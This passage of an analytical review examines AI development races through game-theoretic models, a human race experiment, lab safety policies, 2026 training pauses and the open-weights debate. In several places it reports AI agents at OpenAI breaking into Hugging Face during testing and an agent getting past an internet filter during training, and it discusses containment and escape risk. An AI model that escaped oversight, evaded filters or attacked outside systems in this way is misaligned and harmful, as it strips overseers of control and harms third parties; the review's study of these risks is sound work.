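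| λ > (1 − *g*)α | Pace themselves, but not always race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies will pace themselves at much lower levels of risk. Faster safety research helps because a company that stays within its limits gives up less growth.

In the middle range, a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that could slow down and let the follower catch up. This is worthwhile if the follower will then slow down too. If the follower will keep racing, the leader gets about 0.340 per unit of its current profits by slowing down for a while and 0.345 by racing from the start, so it races, though the difference is tiny.

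Even in the hopeful outcome, the leader loses its lead, because the follower races until the two are level and both companies pace themselves only after that. This may be acceptable in a model where the danger depends only on the most advanced system and both companies know exactly what safety research can handle. It is less reassuring if the follower takes worse precautions, or if the leader needs its lead to make other teams' systems safe.

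#### Hidden progress

Companies can also develop a system internally long before anybody else sees it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay before deployment, during which the hidden system earns nothing and creates no risk. The delay still makes racing more tempting, because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond.

If the risk is low, companies do not pace themselves, no matter how short the delay is. If the risk is high enough, they can pace themselves no matter how long the delay is, although they may still race. At risks in between, pacing works only up to a certain delay. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.6 units of time. A company that raced for that long while its rival kept pacing itself would multiply its profits by about 2.5. The units are arbitrary,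 so the limit can't be used to estimate how many months real companies could keep their models hidden.

The assumption that hidden systems are harmless is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If hidden systems are already dangerous, a longer delay would increase the risk as well as the temptation.

### What makes racing labs go so fast

Armstrong and colleagues combine everything a team stands to lose if a rival wins into one number, *e*. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead separates the reasons for racing and estimates how much each one matters.

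Three labs each choose what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. They keep this share constant during the "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps some value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

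Delay gives safety research more time, which normally reduces the danger. Gan calculates how much one extra month must reduce it before a lab accepts the delay. If a common rule bound all three labs, they would accept a month of delay that reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the cost of waiting a month for their profits. A racing lab requires:

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. In Gan's main case this comes to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

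The ordinary loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 points of this, and the shared hazard accounts for another 0.5. When one of three labs slows down, the total danger falls by only a third as much as if all three did, but that lab still bears the whole loss from its own delay. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

| | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
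|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would spend 50% on capability. The model therefore does not measure how dangerous the race is. It shows what would have to be true if labs raced that fast. In this case, there would have to be a strong contest for the prize, because concern about delayed profits alone could not explain the speed.

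The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the shared-hazard problem is removed first. The two causes multiply each other, so neither order is obviously right, and the average is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

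#### What one careful lab can do

In this model, if one of the three labs drops to the common rule's level of 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from binding all three to the rule. One careful lab helps, but the other two still create most of the original danger.

Better precautions also reduce risk less than one might expect, because labs respond to the lower risk by going faster. The labs normally use 5% of their computing for safety. If every lab has to devote 25% to it, they raise capability research to 75%, the most the requirement allows. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. On this basis, Gan argues that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because they leave each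 lab free to choose its speed.

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder if the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates. These findings agree with the main results of Armstrong and colleagues, although Gan's labs spend the same share on safety and leave less time for it to work, rather than skipping precautions.

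The common rule is the best one for the labs' combined profits, not for society. It results in a takeoff period of almost six years, which may be politically unrealistic. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The model also keeps each lab's choice fixed for the whole period and assumes that the danger ends when the period does.

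### Whether transparency helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are usually safer when they know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies that fully trust each other avoid an endless race if they learn of each other's decisions quickly enough, and that hidden progress makes it harder for companies to slow down. These results partly concern different kinds of information. A company has a reason to take risks if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped.

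That does not remove the conflict entirely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that it helps when companies learn about each other's capabilities, because a company that secretly speeds up will eventually face a rival that speeds up too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues leave no room for such a response, because the race is over after one choice. Which model is more realistic depends on whether anybody can win outright. Companies that release new models every few months can punish each other for years. But if one of them could soon gain a decisive advantage, the threat of a later race would do little to deter it, and its situation would be closer to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

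Gan reaches the most optimistic conclusion about sharing information, but only for an ideal case. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, however, the leader gives up all its safety when teams are exactly level, because teams can still break the tie by skipping precautions. Skipping precautions wouldn't break the tie in Gan's ideal case, because all the labs would get each discovery at once.

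A leak is much closer to the first situation than the second. It gives a follower what the leader knew on one day, and both sides keep their later discoveries to themselves. They end up closer together in the race, but each can still pull ahead, which is the most dangerous combination in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Gan accepts that even deliberate releases fall short of the ideal, because labs publish late, keep some research private and cannot control which foreign rivals read what they publish.

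A related difficulty is that measuring companies' progress to check whether they have slowed down will probably also reveal how far apart they are. If the gap is small, the leader learns that the follower has kept its promise to slow down, but also that the follower would overtake it very quickly if it broke that promise.

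## How people and companies behave when they are racing

In the race models, teams work out their best choice and then make it. Real people may be more careful or more reckless than these teams, and they often copy whoever seems to be doing well.

### When unsafe development spreads

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study a race between teams that copy successful teams instead of calculating the best strategy. They use evolutionary game theory, a set of methods for working out which behaviours spread through a population.

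Two teams race to complete *W* development steps. In each round, each team develops its AI either safely or unsafely. A safe team pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds to finish. Each round, the teams share an income *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*.

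An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this is *p* for a team that is unsafe in every round and half of *p* for one that is unsafe in half the rounds. An unsafe team may also get caught in any round and lose that round's income. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

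Which behaviour spreads depends on how close the prize is. If the finish is a million rounds away, the income from each round matters far more than the prize, and safe teams take over if either the risk of a setback or the chance of detection is high enough. If the finish is close, speed matters most. Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of a setback is 60%. Ignoring the small income from each round, a team's average payoff per round is:

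| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe teams finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each gets 50 per round. An unsafe team with a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and wins 150 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping its winnings, so it expects 60 per round. A team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones.

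Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour tends to take over only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves the teams worse off. Above 78%, the danger to the teams themselves is enough to keep them developing safely.

When the finish is close, it doesn't help a team to start safe and then copy its rival. An unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and the team can't catch up by matching its speed afterwards. Detecting unsafe teams doesn't help much either, because a team that is caught loses one round's income, which is tiny compared with the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result when the team also loses its income in all later rounds. If this is right, the threat of lost sales would do little to restrain a company that thinks it is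 about to build AGI.

When more than two teams are racing, unsafe development occurs across a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

Han and colleagues also argue that regulators should not restrain risk-taking when the risk is low, and should sometimes encourage it. But they judge outcomes by the average payoff of the racing teams, which accounts for setbacks that hit every team but not for harm to people outside the race. An AI that escaped could harm far more people than just its developers, so regulators should probably step in at a much lower level of risk than their model implies.

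### What people did in an experimental race

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of this game on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes the results. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy".

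A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

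A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who made the unsafe choice in three of nine rounds would face a 30% risk if the maximum was 90%. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

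#### Danger made little difference

From the second round on, players made unsafe choices about 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90%. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would influence how they played, but the data did not support this either.

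When the maximum risk was 10%, the figure was 64%. The difference may not mean that danger matters, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics. In the 10% group, 69% of people came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The researchers also added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as expected.

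The rules may explain why even a maximum risk of 90% did not deter people, since a player only had to be slightly less safe than the other to win. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each expects to earn 59 units. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. The player's risk of a setback rises from zero to only 10%, and their expected earnings rise to about 99 units.

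#### Rivals' choices and falling behind

After their planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last choice. Among players whose own last choice was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option after the rival chose the safe one would have about a 65% chance after the rival chose the unsafe one.

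The planned form of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, gives a smaller effect. The odds rise by about a third, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

Players who acted unsafely in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later. Copying could explain this, since two players who copy each other and start with the same choice will keep making it. In the researchers' simulations, starting safe and then copying did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while starting unsafe and then copying did best when it was 60%.

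The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The researchers report that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. But in their most detailed regression, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
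| Both players safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

If both players had just been safe, a player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to stay unsafe. In a simpler regression that ignores these distinctions, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, if anything.

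Even where trailing players did take more risks, they may just have been maximizing their earnings. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could act unsafely without that risk and earn more in every round. A real company that is behind still faces the risk, since its AI can escape whether or not another company finishes first.

#### How far the results carry over to companies

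Unlike somebody playing for a few pounds over 20 minutes, a company has directors, lawyers and a reputation, and its mistakes can harm people who never joined the race. In the experiment, a player's unsafe choices couldn't destroy anything that belonged to someone else, so we can't tell from the results whether players would have taken as many risks with other people's lives.

Players also learned after every round whether the other had been safe, while a company may have only rumours about its rivals' precautions. Secrecy might make companies less likely to copy each other's behaviour, but it could also lead a careful company to cut corners because it wrongly suspects that its rivals already have.

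Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. They may well be right, but every participant in their experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people answer unsafe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, and only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

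### Speed and security at OpenAI

The best accounts of this pressure inside a company come from current and former staff of OpenAI. The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation in November 2026, weeks after OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some took their concerns to top executives and the board, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

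In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, warned in an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in protecting itself. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

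DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke out. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and that the company added no new security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

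This is good evidence that a release date took priority over a precaution at least once. It is less clear how much of OpenAI's poor security was due to its rivals. The complaints began before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race, and Reuters also describes a wish to keep an open research culture, which attracts staff and helps them find new ideas. A fast-growing company may also have weak security even without competitors.

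Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told The New York Times that the runaway agents were in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI, because of its bad security and sloppy training. He added that other companies were not much better. If he is right that OpenAI was worse, competition can't fully explain the problem, because the other leading labs were in the same race.

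### How leaks and racing can feed each other

These accounts suggest a loop. A company in a race neglects security, which makes leaks more likely. A leak helps a follower catch up, so the company feels more pressure to hurry and may neglect security further.

The loop could make a small leak expensive. Suppose a leak costs the leader *d* months of its lead, and each lost month leads it to weaken its security so much that it loses another *k* months on average. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is:

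*d + dk + dk² + … = d / (1 − k)*

With *d* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, a leak that directly shortens the leader's lead by two months ends up shortening it by four. If *k* is 1 or more, the lead keeps shrinking until it is gone. These values are invented, and *k* could well be close to zero.

The evidence for the loop is uneven. The accounts from OpenAI support the claim that racing weakens security, and the breaches at several companies make it easy to believe that weak security leads to leaks. But no known theft of code or documents has clearly helped a competitor catch up, so the evidence that leaks shorten a lead comes mostly from distillation. Formal models, such as that of Armstrong and colleagues, support the claim that a shorter lead results in less care, but the experiment with human players adds little support.

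Discovering a leak can also break the loop by frightening a company into improving its security. OpenAI transferred engineers in August, soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face and outside researchers got into its code.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have written rules under which their own caution depends partly on what competitors do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer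 be in a position to study how to make it safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
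| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

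The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation that matters most for containment. Anthropic might still delay, and version 3.1 makes clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But outsiders can't rely on that freedom as they could on a commitment.

Anthropic's commitment to delay while it is in the lead may rarely apply. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but competitors keep their unreleased models secret and have recently been only weeks or months apart. The commitment also covers only "highly capable" models, and a model could be dangerous well before it meets that standard. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, keeps the appendix on competitors and describes such models as ones that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists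 and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that has doubled the pace of AI progress.

The commitment to match careful competitors looks more useful. If every leading company made it and believed the others, all could be careful without fear of falling behind, like players who start safe and then copy each other. But each company would need strong evidence about all its close competitors, so one secretive or careless company could release all the others from the commitment.

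Anthropic had another reason for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A strict rule is worth less if the company that has to follow it also decides when it applies. The new policy has the same problem, because Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead.

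OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its system for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced version 2 in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

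The conditions make the clause less alarming, because OpenAI can't use it just because it fears falling behind. A competitor must first have released a dangerous system. But the clause still allows the least careful developer to influence how careful OpenAI is. If OpenAI has to be only slightly more protective than that developer, it could lower its safeguards a long way. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but a company could argue that its own system adds little danger once a worse one is available.

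OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may be changed or removed.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several companies slowed down even though their rivals were close behind. OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, according to Axios. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns,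 though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Later that month, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past an internet filter during training, the Press Trust of India reported. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* adds that OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it had resolved the security problem. OpenAI executives had reportedly told staff earlier that tests must go ahead so that models could come out on time.

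Most of these decisions followed an accident or the discovery of a weakness. They show that companies will pause when something has gone wrong, but a plan for containing a really dangerous AI depends on them stopping before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of caution in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He argues in the essay that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no security incident prompted the decision.

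Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make weights and methods harder to steal. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry. If it is, companies that have not done the same work may still have thousands of similar weaknesses.

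Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. The leading company's AI may be its best means of extending its lead, so even two weeks could be a sacrifice. Amodei described the setbacks to Anthropic's launches as costly.

With this delay, Anthropic was more careful than its written commitments required. Nothing in the appendix on competitors obviously called for the delay. Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic could hardly have been sure that nobody else was close.

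#### Whether the pauses contradict the race models

A company can pause for a few weeks and still be racing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that would hate to lose still spends time on precautions, as long as this does not let the follower overtake it. A company with a three-month lead can therefore delay for six weeks and stay ahead. A company that stopped for longer than its lead, or while it was already behind, would be stronger evidence against the models.

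Six weeks is still a long time in this industry, where the median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently been about seven weeks. But making a dangerous system safe might take 18 months or two years.

The companies may also have had selfish reasons to slow down. Another escaped agent could lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Anthropic had made its stock market debut on 19 November, and Scripps News notes that it faces pressure to satisfy investors as well as to keep to its safety values. The two aims did not obviously conflict here. The company's shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement, according to the Financial Times, cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. A single rise in a newly listed company's share price is weak evidence, since other news may have caused it, but investors don't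 seem to have treated the delay as a disaster.

#### Whether rivals gained ground

If competitors used these pauses to catch up or pull ahead, that would confirm the fear behind Anthropic's policy. Public data can't show whether they did. At the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a two-week pause amounts to about half a point of progress and a six-week pause to about 1.6 points, both too small to detect given the index's margins of error.

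Comparison is even harder because several companies slowed down in the same months and none stopped all work. Researchers could use a pause in training to plan experiments or repair tools, and might later recover some of the lost time. Scripps News points out that Anthropic continued to release models during the autumn, but a model released a few weeks after a rival's pause was probably in training before the pause. The effects of Anthropic's own delay would appear only in models that it and its competitors release in 2027, and by then differences in chips, staff and research luck will also have affected the results.

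## Open release and secrecy

A developer that publishes its methods or weights gives followers the same information a leak would. In the earlier example of a 12-month lead, a leader that published its methods on the day its system was ready would be only three months ahead. If it published the weights, it would have no lead over anyone with the hardware to run them.

Many people who favour open release accept this drawback. They think that a powerful AI controlled by one or two companies is itself a danger, or that outsiders who can study a model will make it safer.

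### What a developer can be open about

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that openness is not a single choice. A developer can publish its safety methods but hide its code, or announce what its systems can do without explaining how they work. He reaches different conclusions about each kind of openness:

| What the developer shares | Effect on the race | Bostrom's judgement |
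|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Teams become more alike, so the race tightens | Cheap while advanced AI is far off, dangerous near the end |
| Data | Removes one of the few remaining differences between teams | No separate judgement |
| Safety techniques | Little, unless they reveal something else | Good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | May intensify the race | Mixed, because governments and the public can also prepare |
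| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust, so teams have less to fear from a rival's victory | Generally good |

Most of the paper concerns code and science. If every team has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. Bostrom thinks this matters most at the end of the race, because some of the safety work may depend on the details of the finished system and so can't be done in advance. He imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. A leader less than six months ahead would be overtaken before finishing this work. If enough teams are close behind, at least one of them will probably skip it.

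A close race also rules out safety measures that make an AI less useful, such as containment. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader far ahead of its rivals could tolerate this until it found a better method, but one with close rivals would lose its position.

The harm from publishing AI research depends on when a developer does it. If dangerous AI is still far off, other teams will learn today's methods long before the critical stage anyway, so publishing them now does little harm. A developer could therefore publish openly at first and stop later. But if it keeps the right to stop, it can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and Bostrom notes that this promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

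A believable promise to share the benefits would help, because teams that expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is the gap between the teams divided by their enmity. Suppose openness about code halves the gap from 0.6 to 0.3, while the promise halves enmity from 1 to 0.5. The leader's safety then stays at 0.6, whereas openness alone would reduce it to 0.3.

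Bostrom is tentative about whether openness is good overall, and thinks the answer depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today could gain a great deal if openness brought advanced AI sooner, because almost 1% of them die each year. For anyone who gives future generations equal weight, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, and losing the option to pause is an important drawback.

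### The most careless user

Scott Alexander had made a blunter version of the argument in 2015 in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to the founding of OpenAI, which then planned to make everything it developed available to everyone.

Alexander describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster because he skips the testing, so Dr. Good can win only if he has some other advantage. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good's team. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

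Alexander says this holds only if AI goes from weak to superhuman very quickly and is hard to control. If AI improved slowly and did what its owners wanted, he thinks OpenAI's plan would make sense, since there would be many roughly equal AIs. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, expected those AIs to stop the occasional bad actor. Bostrom doubts this would work even with many AIs. Systems built from the same published code may all share a flaw, and open development makes such similarity more likely.

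The argument fits open weights better than the open code Alexander was writing about, because code alone no longer gives anyone a working AI. But AI has so far improved over years, whereas Alexander's example of a fast takeoff is an AI that is as smart as a cow in January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February. The slower progress has given developers time to test each generation and governments time to react, though a faster jump could still come later.

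He also answers the fear that one company would dominate everyone. Governments tend to break up or regulate companies that grow too powerful, and a company could escape this only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond. In that case, he thinks giving the AI to everyone would be even more dangerous. If a company ended up ruling the world, he would regret it but consider it far better than extinction. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction would weigh these outcomes differently.

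OpenAI did not keep to its plan. It still offers some open-weight models but now keeps its best ones closed. This supports Bostrom's point that a promise of openness is hard to make binding.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open release also make a safety argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can steal them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say open weights let many researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and they compare this to open-source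 software, which now supports most of the internet.

Bostrom suggests that outside scrutiny may help safety more than capability. A developer soon finds out whether its AI works, but it can deceive itself for much longer about whether the AI is safe. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because they benefit from it like everyone else but don't profit from a stronger product.

The comparison with software is less convincing. People can protect themselves from a flaw in open-source software by installing a repair, but repairing an AI model doesn't protect them from someone who has kept the old version to misuse it.

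The supporters' best evidence on defence comes from Hugging Face, which was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents when a closed model refused to help. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026). Defenders do sometimes need a model whose developer can't refuse their requests. However, the developer of a closed model could also solve this problem by checking who its users are and giving trusted defenders fuller access.

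Other security experts have asked for that kind of access. In June, researchers and leaders from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom urged the US government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, which are closed. They thought the restrictions were harming efforts to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). The argument from defence therefore supports wide access, and open release is only one way to provide it.

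Supporters of open release also worry about concentrated power. The letter warns that a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei thinks open weights only shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. Bostrom had made much the same prediction about open code but did not think the shift was necessarily bad, because computing power is fairly widely spread, while a single company or small group might make a decisive discovery and keep it secret.

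### The dispute of July 2026

The letter appeared just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) identifies this release as the trigger for the industry's campaign. The attack on Hugging Face also raised concern about open models, even though closed models had carried it out. Perrigo notes that many people feared worse attacks once open models caught up.

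Four days before the letter, news reports said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence.

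Anthropic joined neither. In a statement on the company's website, Amodei denied that it had ever wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in both China and the United States.

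Both sides had money at stake. Many of the letter's supporters had business interests in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes, while Anthropic and OpenAI faced pressure on their prices from cheap Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. If so, Anthropic's private position may have been tougher than its public one, although a company can oppose a ban on all open models and still want action against particular Chinese companies. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the fight was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the motives, but both arguments still have to be judged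 on their merits.

#### What has happened since

The US government has done little to restrict open models. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, but backed off when the industry objected. On 4 August, the White House told companies it would exempt open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

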